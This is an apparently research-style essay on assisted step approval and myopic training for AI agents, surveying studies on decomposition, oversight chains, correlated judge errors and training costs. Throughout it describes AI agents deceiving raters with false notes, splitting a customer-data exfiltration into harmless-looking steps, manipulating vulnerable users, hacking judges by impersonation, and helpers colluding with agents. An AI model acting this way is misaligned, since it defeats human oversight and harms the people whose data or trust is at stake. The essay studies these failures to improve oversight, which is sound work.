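Factored cognition, Ought's name for the general idea, means reducing a long task to short ones that each make sense on their own. In one of Ought's examples, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements lists the relevant studies and asks of each one whether its subjects resemble that person, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail and draw a conclusion from the rest. Someone could check any of these answers without following the whole investigation. Ought compared this with engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, which came from understanding its parts and the plan rather than from having watched similar telescopes succeed.

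Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They cut each book into passages and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People could rate the model's work at every level without reading the whole book. The researchers estimate that collecting the same data from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

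About 5% of the book summaries were as good as human ones. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary covers his childhood, law school and marriage, while the RL-trained model's best summary starts with his election in 2008. Passages from late in a book also made little sense alone, so the researchers gave the model its earlier summaries along with each new passage. A helper that examines one part of a migration would need similar background.

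The training treated each summary as a separate episode and passed no reward between summaries, as step approval requires. Ought expected pressure to train on outcomes, which would threaten this separation because parts optimised for an overall score soon lose their separate meanings. For instance, if developers tuned the shop's helpers on whether past migrations earned a high reward, the helpers would learn to give whatever answers predict reward, and the rater's scores would again depend on outcomes.

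*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine parts, answered them and gave a confidence score for each answer. People had to answer the parts that scored below 0.8, about 20% of them, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. The study used only questions on which the model had been least confident.

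| Type of question | Change in accuracy with splitting |
|---|---|
| Long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Facts that require a web search (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Deceptive behaviour by an AI (three datasets) | 0 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

The test covered 122 questions, about 15 from each of eight datasets, so a few answers can change these figures a lot. The people were also not experts, which may have hurt results most on the science questions.

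Even the gains are weak evidence that splitting makes people better judges. On the long texts, where accuracy rose most, the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people, so people answering easier questions can hardly explain the improvement. It more likely came from the AI judging nearly all the parts itself. The best combination of people and AI with splitting was right on 69.2% of all 952 test questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

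On the deception questions, people had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, but the model broke down the topic of the conversation instead. When the assistant was giving advice about gardening, the model's sub-questions were about gardening, and none were about the assistant's behaviour. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how to split up an evaluation without losing its purpose. Someone rating an agent's database migration could make the same mistake by asking good questions about the database but not asking why the agent proposed the change.

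### Splitting the raters by expertise

Some judgments may need several kinds of expertise at once but not divide into separate questions. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each specialist only which answers they can rule out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say it isn't heart disease.

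Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, one per specialist, and a program picks the specialist to ask at random. Let $\hat q$ be how often the AI avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. An unbiased estimate of the AI's accuracy is then

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2)$$

If there are four possible answers and the AI avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Ruling out an answer gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more labels. Matching the precision of $n$ correct answers takes

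$$\Big(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\Big)\,n$$

exclusions, where $A$ is the AI's true accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example. For a task that sorts Japanese companies into 16 industries, where the AI was right only about 22% of the time, it is roughly 65 times as many.

On medical abstracts, exclusions alone gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from correct labels. Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, the researchers generated the exclusions from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments did not include specialists' mistakes.

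The formula estimates average accuracy over many questions that each have one right answer, but approving a step requires a score for that particular step, which may have several good alternatives. Only the veto carries over to step approval. A security specialist and a database specialist could each rule out a migration for reasons in their own field, even if neither could say what the agent should do instead. Vetoes would make the agent safer but would not help it learn good steps that are unusual.

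### Do errors add up or cancel?

That depends on how the rater combines the answers. Suppose a judgment is right only if all $n$ sub-answers are right, and each has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If each of eight sub-questions has an independent 5% chance of being answered wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 34%. If helpers split each of the eight into eight more, the chance across all 64 answers rises to 96%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the shuffling puzzle, where the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the agent had been one level down.

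Combining answers can also reduce errors. If 16 cost estimates of similar size have independent errors of about 10% each, their total is off by about 2.5%. A rater can also give every sub-question to three helpers and take the majority answer. If the helpers' errors are independent, this cuts the error rate per question from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of any error among the 64 answers from 96% to 37%.

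Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If the three helpers always make the same mistake, the majority answer is still wrong 5% of the time, so the extra calls don't help. In the shop, every helper might assume that the test database has the same structure as the real one. Their agreement would then make the rater more confident than the evidence justifies.

Existing methods of decomposition have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this the main unsolved problem for decomposition in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They are concerned with AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a low risk. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, the true risk is much higher than it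 looks, even if no single paper contains an error.

Bowkis and colleagues add that some sub-questions will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for the tasks these researchers care about. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow or shrink when the next is trained. It suggested limiting these mistakes by using groups of agents and deliberately searching for errors.

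### Passing oversight up a chain of models

Recursive reward modelling relies on each generation of AI to help oversee the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain of oversight would succeed. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated each model's skill on both sides with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

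In a chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. One failure breaks the chain, so the chance of success after $n$ steps is the product

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

where $G_j$ is the overseer's score in step $j$ and $H_j$ is the score of the model that tries to escape. Engels and colleagues used the results of the games to estimate success when the final model is 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer. They allowed the best number of steps for each game.

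| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

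More steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose this advantage is 300 points, the final model is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing the final model directly succeeds 15% of the time. With three steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 64% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 26% of the time. With six steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 19% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, with a 3% chance of success.

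These estimates don't refute Shah's argument, because the overseers in the games were single models that started out weaker than their opponents, while Shah's overseer starts out stronger and has many helpers. But its lead would have to be large. Even with a 400-point lead at every step, oversight would have only a 62% chance of succeeding across a chain of five steps. Engels and colleagues did not measure how many points splitting the work would add. Their formula also treats the steps as independent, and they acknowledge that links between real steps could make errors grow or shrink.

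### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

Suppose the migration script copies the customer table as a backup, creates a login for the migration tool, and opens a connection to an outside server to report progress. Each step looks ordinary to a helper who checks only that one, but together they let someone outside the company download every customer's address.

Myopic training removes the incentive to spread such a scheme over several steps, but here all of it fits into one step, so the protection depends on whether the rater sees the parts together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that if the evaluation leaves out any aspect of the work, the agent may push that aspect in an undesirable direction. It suggests having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the split omits. It also offers the alternative of judging the split by its real-world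 results, but that would bring outcomes back into the rater's score.

One dataset in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, SHADE-Arena, contains plans of this kind. In it, an AI agent carries out an ordinary office task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one, such as leaking private information. The sabotage succeeded in 71 of the 106 transcripts, so a rater who called every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time. On the test set, a majority vote of unassisted people was right 42% of the time and GPT-5-mini 58%. Across the three deception datasets together, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a system that sends only low-confidence questions to people would not have singled out the model's mistakes.

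People and the model tended to miss different things. People noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage inside routine operations. A rater could use both strengths by adding a question about the step as a whole, such as what the migration would newly allow anyone to do. The answer would include the outside server's access to the customer table, which none of the five questions about the database would have revealed.

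## Can the agent manipulate the assisted rater within a single step?

Suppose the migration script also contains a false note describing the outside server as part of the company's approved monitoring. If the rater believes the note, they score the step highly, and myopic training reinforces the note along with the rest of the step. Theorem 3.1, by Farquhar and colleagues, does not remove this incentive to deceive the rater.

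A helper can make the rater more likely to catch such a step or more likely to approve it. It might look up the server's address and find that the company doesn't own it. But the helper also reads the note, and if it believes the note, the rater has a second apparent reason to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater alone would accept the false note 30% of the time and the helper 10%. If either can reject the step and their errors are independent, the note gets through 3% of the time. If the rater follows the helper, as people often do, it gets through 10% of the time. Training can raise these rates, because an agent trained against the helper's verdicts can learn which notes the helper accepts, and a rater who only follows the helper won't stop them.

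### Training on approval can teach a model to mislead

The best-known experiment on this question is less reliable than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human ratings. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the models were trained, although the work was hardly more often correct. The rate at which they accepted incorrect work rose by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

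*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts 2026) reports serious faults in the original paper's code. The training program had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left more than 85% of the questions unanswerable from the text the model received. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, though that model learned little. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

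The faulty set-up does resemble step approval in one way, which is that the judge lacks information. A reward model without access to the story can't check whether an answer is right, so it rewards answers that sound right. When a rater scores a step in advance, nobody has seen the outcome yet. If the rater can't tell a sound step from one that only looks sound, training won't favour the sound one. Facts from a helper can therefore reduce manipulation even if they never expose a lie, because they make honest work score better.

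In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users of a therapy chatbot rewarded it for endorsing harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged the behaviour, while acting properly with everyone else.

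Each of these therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, so myopic training would not have removed the incentive. Myopic training would have helped in another setting, where the chatbot nudged users towards risky actions because those who took them gave better ratings later in the conversation. The therapy chatbot is a counterexample to the argument in Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that single-step hacks are more likely to be useless than dangerous. However, a rater other than the user would probably not have approved the chatbot's advice.

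Adding an AI judge to filter out bad conversations reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. All the feedback came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues consider it realistic only for certain kinds of people, who are in the minority.

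Later work found milder versions of the same effect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common in a shopping task. On political questions, the increases were about 4% to 10%. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing beliefs behaved substantially worse, partly because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. Guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness. An agent may therefore be able to make a good case for its steps without learning to deceive, but only if someone can tell when it has made something up.

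### Letting the agent argue for its step

The agent often knows more about its situation than anyone else, so its explanation can help the rater foresee a step's consequences. But explaining also gives the agent a chance to persuade the rater, and that risk has grown as AI systems have become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with expert humans in 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence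 for talking with a professional canvasser.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by giving people more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, an AI system did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely detect false claims, whose share had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

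An experiment on hidden persuasion seems more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had shifted by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

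The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because many people never encountered them. Even after the researchers added features to the chatbot to encourage economic topics, 40% of the group had no conversation that mentioned a basic income. A rater can't avoid the subject this way, because their job is to consider the agent's step. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer to the rater's situation by paying people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation and five times that of the eight-week campaign.

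None of these studies involved raters approving an agent's steps. People hold political opinions for many reasons and can rarely check a claim during a conversation, whereas a rater can look up who owns a server. Most of the effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some persuasion might last long enough to make a rater judge the agent's next steps more generously, but myopic training would not reward the earlier explanation for those later ratings.

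Still, the results support strict limits on explanations. A long explanation gives the rater many claims to be impressed by and little time to check each one. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of their critic's messages for the same reason. It would be safer for a helper to extract the factual claims, check each against the files or an outside source, and pass on only those it could confirm. The false note about the server would then earn the agent no credit unless the helper wrongly confirmed it. But the agent would also get no credit for a true explanation that the helper couldn't confirm.

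A rater who read the agent's private reasoning instead of its explanation could still be misled by a sincere-sounding case for a harmful step. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad and found that the reasoning in it often justified whatever behaviour had earned a high reward.

### Helpers that miss what the agent misses

The most convenient helper is often another copy of the agent's own model, or a close relative. It is also likely to overlook the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are with the score

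$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each possible answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more.

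For example, suppose an agent and its helper each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and are fully confident in every answer. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions rather than 1%, so the helper shares 55% of the agent's mistakes.

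Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model to be right 67% of the time, but the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% to 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable.

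Using a different company's model to assist the rater only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

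Kim and colleagues found that AI judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake. In step approval, this would lower the approval ceiling. A helper approves bad steps when it shares the agent's false beliefs, and rejects good steps when it knows less than the agent.

More recent work suggests that the overlap persists. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), separate reviews of the same work by one model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Some of that difference may come from how many problems each model reports. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a cheaper kind of system built for judging, even when the language models were set to think hard.

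Some weaknesses are common to every model tested. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 16% of items in all three attempts. For counting items, the figure was 62%. If an agent works from screenshots, helpers from eight companies could all misread the same screen.

A copy of the agent can still be a useful checker because it can concentrate on one claim, look up evidence that the agent ignored, and compare several attempts that disagree (*VeriHarness*, 2026). But it may never examine an assumption it shares with the agent. In the migration, a copy told to find out who owns the outside server could do so as well as any other model, but one asked only whether the script looks safe might overlook the server for the same reason the agent did.

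*RLVP* (2026) found that a critic using the same model as the agent could spot violations visible on the surface but almost never noticed those that depended on earlier actions, such as overwriting a file the agent had not read. This was true even when the researchers gave the critic the rule, and larger critics were no better. An ordinary program that recorded which files the agent had opened would catch every overwrite of an unread file, so developers should use such programs wherever they can state the rule exactly.

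### Could the helper take the agent's side?

The agent and the helper can make the same errors unintentionally. Collusion would mean that the helper recognised a bad step and approved it anyway, because its training rewarded it for doing so or because both systems had acquired the same goal.

Developers can avoid giving the agent and its helper a shared incentive to mislead the rater. If developers reward both when the rater approves, both gain from a false report. Rewarding the helper for finding flaws that a later check confirms makes its interests differ from the agent's. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdict always helped either the solver or the critic at the other's expense, so the two could not raise their total reward by cooperating, apart from small effects of the penalties for length and formatting.

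The same team tested whether this rivalry could overcome instructions to mislead. They told the solver to give wrong answers and, in one version with a weakened judge, also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. During training, the solver learned to ignore its instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed many of them. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned. An agent and helper that shared a learned goal might accept a lower reward to pursue it, in which case opposed rewards would not stop them from working together.

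To collude, the agent and the helper also need a way to coordinate. A helper that is a copy of the agent can often predict what the agent would do, so it may not need an explicit message. Using a different model makes coordination harder, which may be a better reason to choose one than the modest reduction in shared errors. A helper that sees only the proposed action and the relevant files, without the agent's comments, would also have fewer chances to receive a signal.

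### Why training finds the errors that remain

A judge that is nearly always right on a random sample of steps can still give a poor reward. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives some idea of how many errors the best models still make. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

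These figures come from selected questions and don't give the error rate of a model that judges steps. But they illustrate how an average can hide inconsistency, which training can exploit. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of misleading steps and the agent tries 100 unrelated ones, the judge has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one. An agent may take many thousands of steps during training, and under step approval each one gets a score. If the agent occasionally produces a misleading step that the judge accepts, training makes that kind of step more common, even if the agent doesn't understand the judge's weakness or intend to exploit it.

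In a simplified model of RL, each update multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor that depends on how much better it scores than the alternatives. If $p_t$ is the share of steps that use a trick after $t$ updates, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = e^{\eta\Delta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $\Delta$ is the trick's advantage in score and $\eta$ measures how strongly each update changes the policy. If the odds double with every update, a trick that starts in one step out of 1,000 appears in about half of them after ten updates.

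How far manipulation spreads depends on whether the same trick keeps working. Suppose two judges each accept 3% of misleading steps at first. One errs at random, so it rejects every kind of misleading step 97% of the time, and no kind does well for long. The other always accepts one kind and rejects the rest, so the agent learns to use the kind that always gets a perfect score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reached the same conclusion. Random errors mostly delayed learning, though they could also lower final performance when training was short. Errors that the agent could find and reproduce caused its progress to stall or collapse.

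Asking a judge several times helps only with errors that vary from one try to the next. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver hacked its judge despite eight votes per solution. When trained without a critic, the solver was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

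A critic can detect failures well and still be a bad source of reward. In one *RLVP* setting, the same-model critic was fairly good at judging from finished work whether the agent had followed the intent of its task, but its signal collapsed when it was used for training. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), a critic ranked engine designs well, but training a design generator on its scores did not improve individual designs and removed about two thirds of their variety. Using the same critic to search among the untrained generator's designs worked better. If step approval had this effect, the agent could stop taking unusual but good steps even without learning to deceive anyone.

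Most of this evidence comes from models trained on scores for their finished answers. Of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers*, 44 used Qwen models and none tested judges that act as agents to check the work. Most of the tasks were mathematical. An agent scored on every step gives the judge far more to rate but has less room in each step to hide something. We don't know whether it would find a judge's errors faster or more slowly than a model scored on finished answers.

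### Different models, fresh labels and audits

Developers could require several helpers from different companies to approve each step. If three helpers each miss 10% of misleading steps and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If they all miss the same 4% of misleading steps, at least 4% get through, and training will make those steps more common. The panel would also reject more good steps. If each helper independently rejects 5% of them, the panel rejects about 14%. Different models are therefore worth using, particularly where their strengths differ, but adding more of them cannot remove a weakness they all have.

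Fresh human labels can correct a shared blind spot if people see what the models miss. Biddulph would keep people rating steps throughout training, so that the judge learns from the agent's current kinds of steps as well as its early ones. *Checking the Checkers* supports this with its finding that a judge's accuracy changes as the agent changes. The review also found that when models supplied their own rewards, a small amount of outside checking recovered most of the lost performance.

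The number of labels needed depends on how easily people recognise the trick. The trick that starts in one step out of 1,000 and doubles its odds with every update still makes up only 1.6% of all steps after four updates. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen steps before the first update and after each of these four, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the checked steps contains the trick. But if people recognise the trick only one time in five, the chance that they have caught it by then is about 46%. An agent that misleads only rare, gullible users would be even harder to catch, because most random samples would contain few of those users. Reviewers should therefore take extra samples from unusual cases and from steps whose approval has recently risen.

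Kenton and colleagues mention updating the reward model during training as an alternative to debate, but expect debate to keep working better as models grow more capable. Those updates need new labels, which depend on what people can recognise, while a critic's ability grows with the agent's. The two methods could work together, with critics pointing out possible tricks and people deciding which complaints are valid.

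Developers also need a test that is never used in training, to tell whether a rising approval score means that the agent is improving or that it has learned to fool the judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that check robots' behaviour, explains that ordinary accuracy tests are not enough because a judge's errors tend to average out over examples produced without access to its scores, but not over behaviour optimised against those scores. The survey lists two further measures: how well a policy trained on the judge performs, and how the judge scores examples constructed to look successful when they are not.

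In the shop, auditors could build migrations that contain a known fault and a convincing explanation, and check how often the assisted rater approves them. They could also examine a random sample of the agent's approved migrations more thoroughly than the rater can. If approval rises while audited quality stays flat, developers should stop training and find out why. They should not add the audit score to the reward, since the agent would then optimise against the audit too. Even using the audit to choose among many training runs would weaken it a little, because the chosen run might be the one that happened to fool the auditors.

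Smaller steps limit how much damage one successful deception can do. A rater could separately score copying the customer table, the new login and the outside connection. The agent might still use a false note to win approval for the connection, and each part would look more ordinary on its own. But myopic training would give the agent no reason to use one approved part to prepare for the next.

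## What does assisted approval cost compared with rewarding outcomes?

Judging every step of a task usually takes much more work than checking the result once, although developers can reduce that work by training a model on a sample of judgments. The loss of capability is harder to estimate, because nobody appears to have published a realistic comparison of MONA with ordinary RL. The closest experiments suggest that an agent trained one step at a time can perform about as well as one trained on outcomes when its mistakes are easy to repair.

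### The price of 200 judgments

Developers pay for one check per attempt with an outcome reward, but for a judgment of every step with approval. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the agent attempts it 10,000 times in training, for a total of 2 million steps. The table uses invented prices: $2 for an outcome check, 2 cents for an AI judgment, 50 cents for a debate before an AI judge and $4 for a human judgment. These prices exclude the cost of running the agent.

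| What developers pay for | One attempt | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome check | $2 | $20,000 |
| An AI judgment of every step | $4 | $40,000 |
| A debate before an AI judge at every step | $100 | $1 million |
| A human judgment of every step | $800 | $8 million |
| A debate and a human judgment at every step | $900 | $9 million |
| An approval model trained on a 1% sample | $9.40 | $94,000 |

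For the last row, people judge 1% of the steps after reading a debate about each. An approval model learns from these 20,000 judgments and then scores all 2 million steps for 0.2 cents each. If a task has $T$ steps, people judge a share $q$ of them at a price $h$, and each score from the model costs $m$, then the cost per attempt is

$$T\,(q\,h + m)$$

In this example, approval then costs 200 × (0.01 × $4.50 + $0.002) = $9.40, which is about five times as much as checking outcomes, instead of 450 times as much.

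The total cost depends mostly on how many judgments the approval model needs. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human labels to train a reward model that scores steps in mathematical solutions. At $4.50 each, that many labels would cost $3.6 million. Developers could spread the cost over several agents, but they would still need some new labels as each agent's behaviour changed.

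Outcome labels might replace some step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges trained only on whether final results were right also got better at checking individual steps, though they improved less on agent tasks than in mathematics. Training an approval model this way would be cheaper, but its scores would again depend on outcomes.

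Approval can also save money, because the agent learns more from each attempt. Suppose an agent picks a good step 97% of the time and a single bad step ruins the task. It then completes a 200-step task in about 0.23% of attempts, so developers would pay for about 440 outcome checks, or $880, to see one success. People could judge every step of one attempt for $800. Real agents can often recover from a bad step, so they would succeed more often than in this example. But a single reward at the end does become a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer, as *The Horizon Gap* describes.

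Lindner told Filan that MONA agents explored more efficiently in some of his team's experiments. Training reinforced good first steps early, so the agents spent more of their later attempts in promising situations. He also said producing approval takes a lot of resources, and he considered the overall efficiency an open question.

In one experiment on writing long texts, *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) found that rewarding short stretches of text made each training update slower but shortened training overall. Each update took 52.8 seconds, compared with 45.2 seconds when rewarding the whole text. The model with short-range rewards reached the target quality after 300 updates, or 4.4 hours. The model with whole-text rewards was still unstable after 450 updates and more than 5.6 hours, so part of the time saved may reflect a weak comparison model. These times also exclude human ratings,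 the expensive part of approval, because no person rated the stretches during training.

### How long should a step be?

Developers can also save money by grouping several actions into one step. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, the reader who sketched a debate over every action imagined 10,000 tokens of debate for an action of about ten tokens, or 1,000 tokens of supervision per token of action. Shah replied that with actions so small, a step should contain perhaps 100 of them. If the debate stayed the same length, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1.

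For human raters, the saving shrinks quickly as steps get longer. Suppose a rater needs $f$ dollars' worth of time to catch up with the project before each judgment and $v$ dollars' worth to examine each action. With $N$ actions in the task and $k$ actions per step, the total is

$$C(k) = N\left(\frac{f}{k} + v\right)$$

If $f$ is $3 and $v$ is $1, judging 200 actions one by one costs $800, as in the table. Judging them in steps of ten costs $260 in total, and judging them as a single step costs $203. Cost alone therefore gives little reason to use very long steps. The formula also uses the same examination time per action regardless of step length, which is optimistic when the actions affect one another.

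A better reason for longer steps is that they can make the agent more capable. In a longer step, the agent can try something odd, see the result and build on it before anyone scores the step, so it can learn combinations of actions whose first part would have looked pointless. It can also complete a hack this way, so a longer step has much the same effect as the longer optimisation windows in Camera Dropbox.

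Lindner advised Filan to choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. To find it, developers would have to work out what harm the model could do in a given time and test how well their raters judge work of different lengths. Farquhar and colleagues add that a step should be no larger than raters can evaluate accurately. They expect that the safe step size for strongly superhuman agents may be small and hard to determine.

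Filan suggested that AI help could extend the time over which raters give accurate feedback, and Lindner also said that the choice of step size depends on how well such oversight works on each timescale. The help could then offset some of the extra resources it uses by making longer steps possible. But better judgment doesn't reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone judges it. In the online shop, the agent could spend an hour testing a database migration on a copy of the data, and a well-assisted rater could score the whole hour as one step. Running the migration on the real database should be a separate step, because a mistake there could destroy customers' addresses.

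An agent can think for a long time without taking a long series of unsupervised actions. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a version of the idea that he learned from the AI safety researcher Holden Karnofsky. The agent thinks for up to several hours without access to the internet or to people, and then proposes one action, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, people pause the agent and judge the proposal before the agent acts. Training uses only those judgments. At the prices above, auditing 1% of steps this way would cost $9 per attempt, slightly less than the approval model, but the agent would learn from only two of its 200 steps. Byrnes also warns that hours of private thinking would train the agent to plan well and to work out what its auditors like.

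### Most process rewards are not myopic

Researchers have compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes for years, but most of them haven't measured how much performance is lost through myopic training. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong final answers on school mathematics problems, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. They needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to get correct reasoning as well as correct answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a reward model trained on step labels was significantly better than one trained on final answers at picking correct solutions to harder problems. They used it only to choose among finished solutions, so the result is only weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it trained on the scores.

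Training on outcomes usually gives early steps full credit for what happens later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor to 1. With a lower value, the final reward has almost no effect on what the model learns about the first steps of a long task. At 0.95, a reward at the end of a 200-step task counts at the first step for only about 0.004% of its full value.

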